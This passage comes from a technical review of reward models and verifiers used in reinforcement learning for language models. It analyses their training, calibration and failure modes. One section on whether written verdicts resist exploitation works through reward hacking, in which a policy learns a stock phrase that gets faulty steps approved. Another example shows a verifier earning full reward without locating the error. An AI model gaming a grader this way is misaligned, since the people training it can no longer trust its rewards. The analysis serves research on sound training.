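where c is 1 if its final verdict agrees with the checker and 0 otherwise. The format score f is 1 for a well-formed judgement and drops for faults such as a missing step. As in TIPS, nothing in this reward depends on whether the step marks are right.

The training program turns the policy's outcome rewards and step rewards into separate advantages and then mixes them. With GRPO, it pools the step rewards of all rollouts for the prompt and computes their mean m and standard deviation s. A token's step advantage is the sum of (r_k − m)/s over its own step and all later ones. The full advantage is

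A = (1 − α) A_outcome + α A_step,

where α sets the weight of the verifier's marks.

Suppose the policy writes four five-step solutions to the rectangle problem, and two of them contain the faulty division in step 3. The verifier marks steps 3 to 5 of those two solutions incorrect and all other steps correct. Then m is 0.08 and s is about 0.18, and a faulty solution gets the following advantages.

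| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step reward | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Step advantage | −3.27 | −3.93 | −4.58 | −3.06 | −1.53 |
| Full advantage, α = 0.1 | −1.23 | −1.29 | −1.36 | −1.21 | −1.05 |

Step 3 gets the largest penalty, but the correct steps before it get penalties nearly as large, because the sum for each step includes every later mistake.

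Dividing by K is meant to stop the policy from gaining by writing more or fewer steps. Subtracting m at every step partly undoes this, much as PRIME's per-token baseline does. In a fully approved solution, the first step's advantage is (1 − Km)/s, which with the values above is 3.27 for five steps and 1.09 for ten. Early in training, when the verifier may reject most steps, m is negative and extra steps raise the total.

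### How often Tango updates the verifier

Tango updates the policy three times for each verifier update, because the policy improves more slowly. A run of 200 policy updates includes about 67 verifier updates, plus 40 warm-up updates before policy training begins. For each verifier update, the current policy writes one new solution per problem and the verifier judges it five times. GRPO then compares the five judgements. Early solutions are mostly wrong, so Tango gives extra weight to judgements of correct ones to keep the verifier from rejecting everything.

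The policy starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned on worked answers. The verifier starts from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which handles longer texts but is worse at mathematics, so it has no initial advantage over the policy. When a verifier is instead trained on a stronger model's judgements, that model's ability limits what the verifier can learn.

Written judgements take more compute than an implicit PRM's scores. If the batch size of 256 counts problems, one cycle of three policy updates and one verifier update requires 4,096 solutions and 5,120 judgements. Each judgement has to comment on every step, so it is probably about as long as the solution. The two models together would then generate more than twice as much text as the policy alone. PRIME avoids this extra generation because its PRM only processes text that the policy has already written.

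### The verifier's accuracy

*RL Tango* reports the following F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted only | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| EurusPRM-7B | 56.6 | 43.0 | 27.3 | 26.8 | 38.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
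| Tango's verifier, 7B | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, prompted only | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

The average for EurusPRM, Cui and colleagues' pretrained implicit PRM, is recalculated from its four scores because the paper's figure of 35.1 does not match them.

Tango's verifier beats Skywork-PRM-7B by 15 points on each of the two hardest parts and loses by 18 points on the easiest. It also beats a mathematics model ten times its size on the hard parts, though not on average. These results are good for a verifier that learned only from final answers, but the paper's claim to the best result among models of 7 and 8 billion parameters depends on which models it includes, and it leaves out Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which scored 56.5 in Fan and colleagues' tests. TIPS used newer models and later did far better with outcome labels and a fixed set of solutions,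 so a high F1 doesn't require training the verifier alongside a policy.

One of the paper's sample judgements shows how a verifier can earn its reward without finding the error. The problem asks how many integers n make an expression containing log n a real number. The 17-step solution first goes wrong in step 12, where it gets the sign of a fraction wrong. The verifier marks step 11 incorrect, although that step only lists the intervals to examine. The verifier has confused intervals of log n with intervals of n. It still correctly judges the solution as a whole to be wrong, so it would receive the full reward for correctness.

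The paper tracks the accuracy of the mathematics verifier's verdicts during training, but not of its step marks. The two accuracies can diverge, as they did when Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a close relative of Tango's verifier.

### Whether written verdicts are harder to exploit

*RL Tango* argues that its rewards are harder to hack than PRIME's because they are stochastic. In PRIME, a given PRM always gives the same response the same score. Tango samples the verifier's judgement, so the verifier may mark the same step correct once and incorrect the next time.

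Randomness alone should do little to stop the policy from learning to exploit the PRM. Suppose the policy learns that writing "it is easy to check that" gets a faulty step approved 90% of the time. The step's average reward is (0.9 − 0.1)/K = 0.8/K. A deterministic PRM that always gave the step 0.8/K would provide the same average incentive. Policy updates add up over many rollouts, so the policy can learn the trick from either PRM. Sampling mainly makes the updates noisier.

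Two other features of the verifier could help. It works through a step before judging it, so it may detect a false claim that an implicit PRM's token probabilities do not reveal. Its step rewards also never exceed 1/K, whereas an implicit PRM's scores have no fixed upper limit once the policy has moved away from the reference model. Both features could help just as much if the verifier always gave the same answer.

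The experiments do not isolate the effect of sampling. In the comparison with PRIME, the policies start from the same base model and use the same data, but the scoring models differ in how they produce scores, how they learn, how often they change and how much weight their scores get. A direct test would use the same verifier in two runs, rewarding each solution with a single sampled judgement in one run and the average of many in the other.

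Tango also reduces the verifier's influence during training. With GRPO, α falls exponentially from 0.1 to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking. At α = 0.001, the verifier contributes about −0.005 to the advantage of step 3 in the example above, compared with about −1 from the answer checker. At that point, exploiting the verifier's errors would gain the policy little, even if they were easy to exploit.

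The experiment closest to a test of updating used a much simpler task: joining the last letters of up to 12 words, one word per step, so that a program could check every step. The policy and the verifier were both 1.5-billion-parameter models that had first trained for a few dozen steps, mainly to learn the format. Updating both produced the best policy. When the verifier stayed frozen, the policy made no progress for the first 20 steps, then improved as α fell, but ended up worse than a policy trained without a verifier.

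This result shows that a bad verifier can do harm, but it is weaker evidence about distribution shift. The frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the experiment did not test whether a good verifier becomes unreliable as the policy changes. The result does count against the claim about randomness, because the frozen verifier also gave sampled, written verdicts, and these did not protect the policy from the verifier's mistakes.

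When the policy was frozen instead, the verifier soon stopped improving. *RL Tango* attributes this to a lack of new kinds of solution to learn from. The frozen policy still generated new samples, but all from the same distribution.

### SPRO: the policy as its own scorer

SPRO uses the same log-ratio as an implicit PRM but puts the policy in the numerator:

q_{i,t} = Σ_{j≤t} β log( π_θ(y_{i,j}) / π_ref(y_{i,j}) ).

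Here y_{i,j} is token j of rollout i, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference model π_ref is a fixed copy of the initial policy. Wu and colleagues call this running total the cumulative process reward. Their full definition adds the value of the prompt, which cancels in what follows because it is the same for every rollout.

SPRO then compares rollouts token by token. At position t, it subtracts the average running total of all the rollouts for that prompt that are at least t tokens long. The result, called the masked step advantage, is added to the GRPO outcome advantage:

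A_{i,t} = A_outcome,i + q_{i,t} − mean of q at position t.

If four rollouts have running totals of +0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.4 at token 80, the average is +0.1 and their step advantages are +0.2, −0.2, −0.3 and +0.3. If only the last rollout reaches token 130, the average there is its own running total, so its step advantage is zero. A response therefore can't get extra step reward just by being longer than the others, as it could under the per-token reading of PRIME's baseline.

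However, rollouts at the same position may be at different stages of the solution. At token 80, one may be calculating the area of the rectangle while another is still restating the problem. The difference between their running totals then partly reflects wording and pace.

SPRO needs no separate refitting because its scorer changes whenever the policy does. In Wu and colleagues' timings, a training step took 228 seconds with SPRO, 272 with GRPO and 1,068 with PRIME. SPRO was faster than GRPO because its responses were shorter. PRIME took almost four times as long as GRPO, which is hard to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' timings, where PRIME took 28% longer than outcome rewards alone. Both groups trained 7-billion-parameter models on eight A800 GPUs with 256 prompts and four rollouts per prompt, so much of the discrepancy probably comes from the software. Dropping the PRM saves time, but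 perhaps much less than Wu and colleagues measured.

### What a policy loses by scoring itself

Wu and colleagues justify dropping the PRM with a proof and an argument. They prove that any language model is the optimal policy for some reward function, so its probabilities always imply token scores. But this holds even for an untrained model, as does Yuan and colleagues' identity for the running total, so it does not connect the scores with correct answers.

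They argue that the policy approximates the best possible policy, so its probabilities should give better scores than a separate PRM's. If the PRM scored answers better, they reason, it would also be the better policy. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Razin and colleagues contradict this, since their reward models scored answers well but were bad at producing them.

PRIME's PRM also has a loss that lowers its score for a response when the response is wrong. SPRO has no such loss, so outcome labels change its scores only by changing the policy. A habit that the policy has picked up by mistake therefore gets a high score because it has become more probable.

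In this formula, as in PRIME, anything that depends only on earlier tokens cancels on average, and so do the other rollouts' totals. This leaves the current token's score, which is positive if the policy already gives that token a higher probability than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50%, and the policy now gives the first 60% and the second 40%. With β = 0.05, their scores are about +0.009 and −0.011. The step advantage then raises the first token's probability further, whether or not that token leads to right answers.

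On average, then, SPRO's step advantage pushes the policy further from its starting point, the opposite of a KL penalty's effect. Clipping, the prompt filter and SPRO's division by response length make this result inexact, but they add no information about which steps are right. The push may still speed up training when most of the policy's earlier changes were improvements, since it acts somewhat like a higher learning rate for them, but only the outcome advantage distinguishes good changes from bad ones.

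A self-reinforcing reward could make training unstable, and Wu and colleagues' ablation shows some instability. The table gives the policy's accuracy in per cent at different training steps.

| Version | Step 120 | Step 160 | Step 400 | Step 412 | Step 596 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-ratios, grouped as in PRIME | 35.6 | 11.4 | – | – | – |
| Running totals | 33.8 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 11.1 | – |
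| Running totals compared at the same position (SPRO) | 33.8 | 35.4 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 39.9 |

Both simpler versions collapsed, while full SPRO remained stable until the end of the run. The collapses are consistent with the feedback loop described above, but the paper does not establish their cause. Each version also appears to have been run only once. The paper does not test whether the step scores are accurate, on ProcessBench or by using them to choose among answers. The policies' improvement alone does not show that SPRO identifies good steps, because the push away from the starting model could account for some of it.

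Placing the policy in the denominator has the opposite effect. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* does this for agents, using a separate implicit PRM in the numerator and the latest policy as the reference model. If the PRM gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.5, the action has a positive score. If the PRM stays fixed, the score falls to zero once the policy also reaches 0.6 and becomes negative beyond that. Refitting the PRM can then raise or lower its probability for the action, depending on how the agent's latest attempts turned out.

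Updating the reference model also makes the running total more relevant to the agent, because the total then describes continuations the current agent might produce rather than those of an older policy.

### Refitting on human critiques

Wang and colleagues train a policy that is itself a judge. It reads a request and two responses, writes a critique and chooses between the responses. Human preferences provide the outcome labels, but with only two possible answers, the judge can often guess correctly after a poor critique. Among Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices, 34% came with a flawed critique, and for one 7-billion-parameter judge the share was 44%. In mathematics, the researchers found that right answers very rarely came from invalid reasoning.

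They therefore reward the critique as well. GPT-5 mini extracts the main arguments from the judge's critique and from a human critique of the same two responses, then measures their overlap with an F1 score. The judge's reward is

R = 1 + λP if it prefers the right response, and 0 if it prefers the wrong one,

where P is 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight of at most 1. A badly formatted answer gets −1. In this setting, the "process" is the critique as a whole, so the method does not score individual steps.

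To check this measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. GPT-5 mini's overlap score agreed with their labels on 42. When they asked the same model directly whether each critique was right, it agreed with their labels on only 24. The human critique evidently gives the model information it could not reliably work out itself, although 49 examples are too few for a precise estimate.

Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples have a human critique. For the others, the reward comes from MetaRM, a language model with an added layer that outputs a number. It reads the request, the two responses and the judge's critique, and learns to predict R by minimising the squared error. Each training iteration has four stages:

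1. The judge writes several critiques for each example in the batch.
2. The program computes R for the examples that have human critiques and updates MetaRM on them.
3. The updated MetaRM scores the judge's critiques on the remaining examples.
4. GRPO updates the judge on all of the examples.

MetaRM can add to the reward only when the judge has chosen the right response. If λ is 1 and MetaRM predicts 1.4, a right choice gets 1.4 and a wrong choice gets 0. A prediction below 1 leaves the reward for a right choice at 1.

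Unlike PRIME's PRM in the update-first version, MetaRM learns from one set of examples and scores another, so it can adapt to the judge's latest way of writing without having seen the answers.

Refitting also requires no new human work, because each human critique describes two fixed responses and remains valid however much the judge changes. GPT-5 mini only has to repeat the comparison. This is cheaper than asking people to grade each new critique, but it works only when what people assessed stays the same during training. A person's marks on the steps of one solution would not carry over to a new solution.

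Wang and colleagues compared several versions of MetaRM. The table shows the trained judges' average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Version | Qwen, 7B (%) | Llama, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No MetaRM | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Frozen MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Updated MetaRM | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Updated MetaRM, faster learning | 54.1 | – |

Most of the gain came from using MetaRM, even when it was frozen. Updating it added another 0.6 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Llama, and three quarters of the Llama gain came from a single benchmark. Faster updates, with twice the learning rate and two passes over each batch, were worse for Qwen than leaving MetaRM frozen. The researchers conclude that adapting too quickly destabilises training.

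They also measured MetaRM's own accuracy, which is more direct evidence of distribution shift. The frozen version started out about as accurate as the updated one but gradually got worse as the judge changed, while the updated one stayed accurate. However, the test examples came from HelpSteer3, the same dataset that supplied the human critiques for refitting. Most of the examples MetaRM had to score came from other datasets, including ones on mathematics, code and safety. Its accuracy on those datasets is unknown because they have no human critiques to compare with.

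In the main experiment, critique rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores behind it average 63.4%. This corrected average is barely higher than the 63.3% for a version whose MetaRM also trained on rough labels from the other datasets. The results therefore give little support to the paper's conclusion that MetaRM does better when it learns from HelpSteer3 alone.

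With the 7-billion-parameter judge, each training iteration took 196 seconds, including 41 seconds for MetaRM. Training on outcomes alone took 156 seconds per iteration. Most of the comparison with human critiques ran while the judge was still generating text, which kept the increase to 26%.

Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, extending the method to mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check but can be compared with a known solution. A reference solution may be a less reliable guide than a human critique, since a valid proof can use a completely different approach. For larger models, they suggest letting the policy make the comparison itself, and cite *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a paper on self-verifiable mathematical reasoning, as an example.

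### Alternating updates from choices between responses

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, start with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and refit its reward model throughout training. Their reward model gives one score to a whole response, so it is an ORM and has no step scores. It learns from choices between two responses, Y and Y′, and predicts that Y will win with probability

p = e^{r(Y)} / ( e^{r(Y)} + e^{r(Y′)} ),

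where r is the score. A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning.

In each round, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the program submits two of the responses for a choice between them, then updates the reward model on the 64 choices. It uses the updated reward model to guide two sets of policy gradients, one for the same prompts and one for 64 new prompts that receive no choices. Each of the 128 prompts contributes four ordered pairs of responses, so 64 choices lead to 512 training signals for the policy.

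For each pair, training raises or lowers the probability of Y in proportion to p − 1/2. If p is 0.7, the signal is +0.2 for Y, and −0.2 for Y′ when the pair is reversed. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent weights, so the reference point slowly follows the policy, whereas in SPRO it stays at the initial policy.

In the researchers' experiments, earlier algorithms of this kind improved at first and then got sharply worse. Lower learning rates delayed the drop but reduced performance. Adding a small positive constant to every signal, which they call an affirmative nudge, prevented the drop. With a constant of 0.05, the signals of +0.2 and −0.2 become +0.25 and −0.15. The paper does not explain why this works. One possible reason is that making a poor response less probable can shift probability to even worse text that the policy has never sampled, and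 the nudge keeps more probability on responses the reward model has scored.

Their most efficient version also chooses which pairs of responses to have labeled. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates the score separately, and picks the pair whose predicted winner varies most across the networks. The labels therefore go to the pairs the reward model is least certain about, rather than to pairs that differ only in wording, from which it would learn little.

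With fewer than 20,000 choices, this version matched a policy trained the usual way on 200,000 choices, with the reward model fitted once to responses from the starting policy. The tenfold reduction comes from continual updating and better selection of pairs combined. The paper's claim of a thousandfold reduction is an extrapolation that compares one million choices with one billion, although the training set contained only 200,000 prompts with one choice each.

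In these experiments, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated people's choices; no people took part. The same simulator judged the final policies, so a policy that exploited a fault in it would appear to have improved. The simulator also turns scores into choices by the same formula that the trained reward model assumes. Real people may be less consistent or follow a different pattern, so the savings could be smaller with them.

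Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, but could not make this competitive. This suggests that a separate reward model is useful when labels are scarce, because it can score responses that nobody has compared. The finding applies less to SPRO, because an answer checker already labels every rollout and a PRM could only add distinctions between steps or between rollouts with the same mark.

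## Keeping the updated model accurate during training

Refitting a reward model on the policy's latest rollouts does not always keep it accurate. Two comparisons of frozen and updated PRMs had opposite results.

Cui and colleagues measured a PRM's accuracy by pairing correct rollouts with incorrect ones and counting how often the PRM scored the correct one higher. When they froze EurusPRM, their pretrained implicit PRM, its accuracy started high and gradually fell as the policy changed. The PRMs they updated in every iteration became more accurate during training. Updating EurusPRM also led to a better policy than freezing it.

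*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* tested IPVRM, its reward model for prefixes, while training Llama-3.2-1B. When IPVRM was updated without corrections, its accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen IPVRM. Two corrections for unequal numbers of right and wrong labels each stabilised training, and using both worked best.

### Why plain updating can fail

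An imbalance between correct and incorrect rollouts probably explains most of the conflict, although neither paper tests this directly. If 10% of the policy's rollouts are correct, a reward model that labels every rollout incorrect is 90% accurate, but its scores are useless for training because they are all the same.

Cross-entropy training first moves an implicit PRM towards predicting the average success rate for every rollout. A new implicit PRM predicts a 50% chance of success for every rollout, which gives an average loss of 0.69. If 10% of rollouts succeed, learning to predict 10% for all of them reduces the loss to 0.33. The loss therefore falls by more than half before the PRM can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The PRM can achieve this by making all of the policy's usual wording less probable.

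IPVRM's margin makes this pull stronger. If a model gives every rollout the same score, its loss is lowest at a score of −2.2 (a 10% chance) without a margin and at −7.1 with IPVRM's margin of 5.

PRIME's prompt filter limits the imbalance. Right answers make up between 25% and 75% of the four rollouts for each mathematics problem that passes.

IPVRM's training program was supposed to do the same by drawing 512 prompts and selecting 256 that had both right and wrong rollouts. With Llama-3.2-1B, there were probably too few such prompts, because on average only 7.7% of this policy's training rollouts were right, even with both corrections. At four rollouts per prompt, about 158 of the 2,048 rollouts would be right, so at most about 158 prompts could have had a right one. (If the 7.7% covered only the selected prompts, they still cannot all have had mixed results, because at least 25% of their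 rollouts would then have been right.) If prompts with only wrong rollouts filled the remaining places, right answers made up at most about 15% of the reward model's training data.

Results for Qwen3-0.6B, where 23.5% of training rollouts were correct, fit this explanation. The table shows the policy's average accuracy on five sets of math problems. All three versions used DistRL, a training method that also updates likely tokens the policy did not pick.

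| Reward model and updating | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, plain updating | 14.7 |
| IPVRM, plain updating | 15.4 |
| IPVRM, both corrections | 16.7 |

With plain updating, the policy still scored 15.4%, above the 14.5% that the same model reached with GRPO and outcome rewards alone, although the different training method may account for some of that gap. The corrections added 1.3 points. About two thirds of that gain came from the Minerva and AMC problems, while accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed level. Each version appears to have been trained only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

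Learning speed may also have contributed to the failure on Llama. IPVRM's learning rate during reinforcement learning was 10⁻⁴, a hundred times PRIME's. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the IPVRM experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights and usually needs a higher rate. Still, a fast-learning reward model can change a lot after one unbalanced batch. In the MetaRM experiments, faster updates were worse for the Qwen judge than no updates.

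Measured accuracy also depends on the metric. If 90% of rollouts are wrong, a model that gives every rollout the same low score is 90% accurate when each prediction counts equally, but is at chance at ranking a right rollout above a wrong one. The fall towards chance in the IPVRM experiment is therefore consistent with a collapse to uniformly low scores if accuracy was based on pairs or gave both labels equal weight, but *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* does not define its measure.

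### IPVRM's two corrections

Both corrections use μ, the share of a prompt's rollouts that are right.

The loss weights each correct rollout by 1 − μ and each incorrect one by μ, where μ is the success rate. If 10 of 100 rollouts are correct, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the correct and incorrect groups have the same total weight (10 × 0.9 = 90 × 0.1 = 9).

The shifted decision boundary adds a number to the score before the sigmoid function turns it into a prediction:

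V = log( μ / (1 − μ) ).

When the success rate is 10%, V is −2.2. If we ignore the margin, a score of 0 now gives a prediction of 10%, which is the right average for this prompt. Lowering every score no longer reduces the reward model's loss, so the model must learn which responses are better or worse than usual.

However, the shift seems too small to do this with a margin of 5. For a model that gives every rollout of this prompt the same score, the shift raises the best score only from −7.1 to −4.9. Yet the shift stabilised training even without the loss weights.

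Prompts with no correct rollouts may explain why. For these prompts μ is 0, so the loss weight of every rollout is also 0. The shift has nearly the same effect, because V becomes minus infinity, or a large negative number if the program limits it. The predicted chance of success is then practically zero, leaving almost no loss to reduce. Either correction therefore removes unsolved prompts from the reward model's training, as PRIME's filter does. Much of the benefit on Llama-3.2-1B may have come from this removal, and a run with plain updating and a strict filter would show how much.

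Cui and colleagues tested their filter only when training with outcome rewards, and it made the training rewards much less variable. They did not measure how much it helps the PRM.

### Verifiers that reject everything

Generative verifiers can collapse in a similar way, and they have a harder time recovering. Early in Tango's training, most of the policy's solutions are wrong. *RL Tango* reports that with ordinary GRPO, the verifier quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time.

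GRPO makes this collapse stable because it compares the verifier's five judgements of the same solution with each other. If all five are "incorrect", they get the same correctness reward, even when the solution is right. Their advantages are then zero unless they differ in format, so training does not push the verifier back towards accepting right solutions.

Tango therefore multiplies each judgement's advantage by a weight inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions in the same class, right or wrong. With 10 right and 90 wrong solutions, a judgement of a right solution gets √(90/10) = 3 times the weight of a judgement of a wrong one. This reduces the imbalance in total weight from 9:1 to 3:1. A moving average keeps the weights from changing abruptly between batches. The weights can help prevent a collapse but can't reverse one, because a zero advantage stays zero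 whatever the weight.

A less extreme imbalance can cause the same problem. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), about 75% of the solutions used to train a verifier with reinforcement learning were wrong, and the verifier soon tended to call every solution false. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. PRIME's filter also allows prompts where 75% of the rollouts are wrong, but its cross-entropy loss is less likely to leave the PRM stuck predicting failure, because the loss still strongly raises the score of a right rollout that the PRM gives a 10% chance of success.

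*CoVerRL* (2026), which trains a policy and a verifier together without answer labels, also balances the verifier's training data. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a right solution, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Given one solution of each kind, the expected number of correct judgements is

a + (1 − b) = 1 + (a − b).

When a verifier is trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, accepting everything or rejecting everything gets only half of its judgments correct. It can do better only by accepting right solutions more often than wrong ones. With nine wrong solutions for each right one, a verifier that accepts right solutions with probability a and wrong ones with probability b is expected to make a + 9(1 − b) correct judgments out of 10, so rejecting everything gets 9 correct. *CoVerRL* describes balanced training as equivalent to implicit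 preference optimisation. Pairwise losses such as DPO have a similar advantage, since raising or lowering both scores by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

Reweighting also helped in *LaSeR* (2025), which trains a 7-billion-parameter policy to score its own answers using the probability of a single token at the end. Weighting the loss by class made the policy less biased towards the more common label and kept its reasoning accuracy high.

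### Reusing old rollouts

PRIME, Tango and IPVRM refit their reward models on the current policy's rollouts. Stored rollouts from earlier in training could supply more correct answers when the latest batch has few.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses a store of this kind in CARE, a method that obtains true answers for some training problems, uses provisional labels for others, and drops the rest. Two small classifiers sort the problems into these groups. They learn during the policy's training from examples with true labels in the store, sampled evenly from both classes. This is only indirect evidence for PRMs, because the classifiers do not score steps.

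Old rollouts are safer for training whole-response scores than for training prefix values. The label of a complete response doesn't change as the policy improves, but the value of a prefix depends on the policy that finishes the response. Early in training, the policy may have failed four times out of five after "6w = 30", while a later version succeeds four times out of five. Training IPVRM on the early rollouts would lower its score for a prefix that has become promising.

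### Which model to use as the reference

The score of an implicit PRM also depends on the reference model in its denominator. Cui and colleagues got similar training rewards whether the reference was the starting policy or the current one. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, the current policy was clearly the better reference.

| Policy | Starting policy as reference (%) | Current policy as reference (%) |
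|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The paper attributes the difference to variance. The running total at a prefix corresponds to an exponential average over the reference model's continuations, but the training rollouts come from the current policy. Estimating that average from these rollouts requires weighting each one by its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy.

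Suppose the starting policy gave each of two tokens a probability of 50%, and the current policy gives them 99% and 1%. The weights are 0.5/0.99 ≈ 0.505 and 0.5/0.01 = 50. Over samples from the current policy, they average 1, but their variance is about 24, because about one sample in a hundred counts 99 times as much as each of the others. The weights of successive tokens multiply, so the variance can become much larger over a long response. If the current policy is the reference model, every weight is 1.

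This argument doesn't fully explain the results, because the reward model's training never estimates this average from samples. The program computes each rollout's log-ratio directly from the two models' probabilities, and the loss contains no such weights.

A more likely reason is that a fixed reference model rewards the policy for changes it has already made. If π_start is the starting policy and π_now the current one, the log-ratio for a token splits into two parts:

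log( π_φ / π_start ) = log( π_φ / π_now ) + log( π_now / π_start ).

The last term is the self-reinforcing one that SPRO uses as its score. Using the current policy as the reference removes it.

The term should matter less in PRIME, where on average the PRM affects the policy only through the score of the whole response. The outcome labels train that score directly, so the reward model can learn to offset the extra term in the total. DistRL uses the scores of individual tokens, including ones the policy did not pick, and the labels do little to correct those scores. The two papers also used different measures, with Cui and colleagues comparing training rewards and the IPVRM comparison using test accuracy.

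### Ranking and calibration

A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose the policy writes ten rollouts, four of them correct, and two PRMs predict each rollout's chance of being correct.

| | PRM A | PRM B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for each right rollout | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Prediction for each wrong rollout | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brier score | 0.298 | 0.240 |
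| Expected calibration error | 0.46 | 0 |

PRM A ranks every correct rollout above every incorrect one, but its average prediction is 0.78 when only 40% of rollouts succeed. PRM B predicts 0.4 for every rollout, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish correct rollouts from incorrect ones.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group similar predictions, find the gap between each group's average prediction and its success rate, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. PRM A's expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46. Lower is better for both measures, so both favour PRM B. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that measures based on groups can reward a model that always predicts the average success rate. Calibration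 is therefore informative only alongside a measure of ranking.

When a PRM is used to choose the best of several answers, only the order of its scores matters, as Park and colleagues point out. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores. Doubling every PRM score in PRIME would keep the ranking but double the PRM's weight relative to the answer checker's. Adding the same amount to the scores of all of a prompt's rollouts does less harm, because the leave-one-out baseline can cancel it. A PRM used for rewards therefore needs a stable scale, but its scores need not be literal probabilities.

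### How a policy's improvement affects calibration

A frozen PRM can lose its calibration even if its original predictions were perfect. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of its prediction for a prefix into two parts:

prediction − q_new = (prediction − q_old) + (q_old − q_new).

Here q_old is the chance of success under the policy that produced the training labels, and q_new is the chance under the current policy. If q_old is 0.60, q_new is 0.80 and the PRM predicts 0.65, the total error is −0.15. The PRM's own error contributes +0.05, and the change of policy contributes −0.20.

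To measure the effect of a change of policy, Qiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on problems that include images. On familiar problems, the PRM's errors were spread around zero when the policy was the same one that had produced the labels. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, the PRM generally overestimated the chance of success, and did so by more on problems from outside its training data.

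Park and colleagues also found that well-known PRMs overestimate success, particularly with weaker models and harder problems. They suggest this happens partly because a PRM's input does not show which model will continue the solution. During reinforcement learning, the policy usually improves, so a frozen PRM should begin to underestimate its chances of success. The PRM's ranking of prefixes could still hold if the policy improved by similar amounts at every prefix. Refitting the PRM on recent rollouts trains it to predict the current policy's success, which can correct both overestimates and underestimates.

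### What the corrections do to predicted probabilities

The changes that keep updating stable also make the scores harder to read as probabilities. The table gives the σ(v) that would minimise the loss for three prefixes if the reward model could fit each prefix exactly. The hard prompt has a 10% success rate overall, and the easy one has 90%. The last three rows leave out the margin.

| Loss | Hard prompt, true chance 10% | Hard prompt, true chance 50% | Easy prompt, true chance 90% |
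|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Margin of 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Loss weights | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Shifted boundary | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Weights and shifted boundary | 90% | 99% | 10% |

The margin pushes predictions towards 0 and 1. The loss weights multiply the predicted odds of success by (1 − μ)/μ, which is 9 for the hard prompt, so a 10% chance becomes 50%. The shifted boundary has the same effect on σ(v), but adding V back to the score recovers the true probability. The effect of the loss weights can also be reversed if μ is known.

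Using both corrections shifts the scores twice, so prefixes on hard prompts get higher scores than equally typical prefixes on easy prompts. The order within each prompt stays the same. IPVRM's policy update also standardises its token signals within each prompt, which should remove much of the shared shift. But the scores are still unreliable for comparisons across prompts, such as deciding which problems need more attempts.

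Like the implicit PRM's scores, IPVRM's scores have an upper limit because almost none of the reference model's own responses can have a log-ratio of 10 or more. For a 500-token response, a log-ratio of 10 gives v = 10 × 10/500 = 0.2 and σ(v) = 0.55. If the current policy is the reference model, almost none of its new 500-token responses can get a prediction above 55%, even for a problem it always solves.

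*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* reports average scores during training that allow a rough check. In the table, v is the paper's average log-ratio per token multiplied by 10.

| Policy | Average v | σ(average v) | Rollouts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.40 | 20% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.78 | 14% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.40 | 40% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.24 | 44% | 15.9% |

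The sigmoid of an average differs from the average prediction, but the mismatch is large. The most successful policy has the lowest average score, and the two weakest have the highest. Combining the weights and the shifted boundary could cause this reversal, although the reward models also differ in other ways.

### Measuring calibration during training

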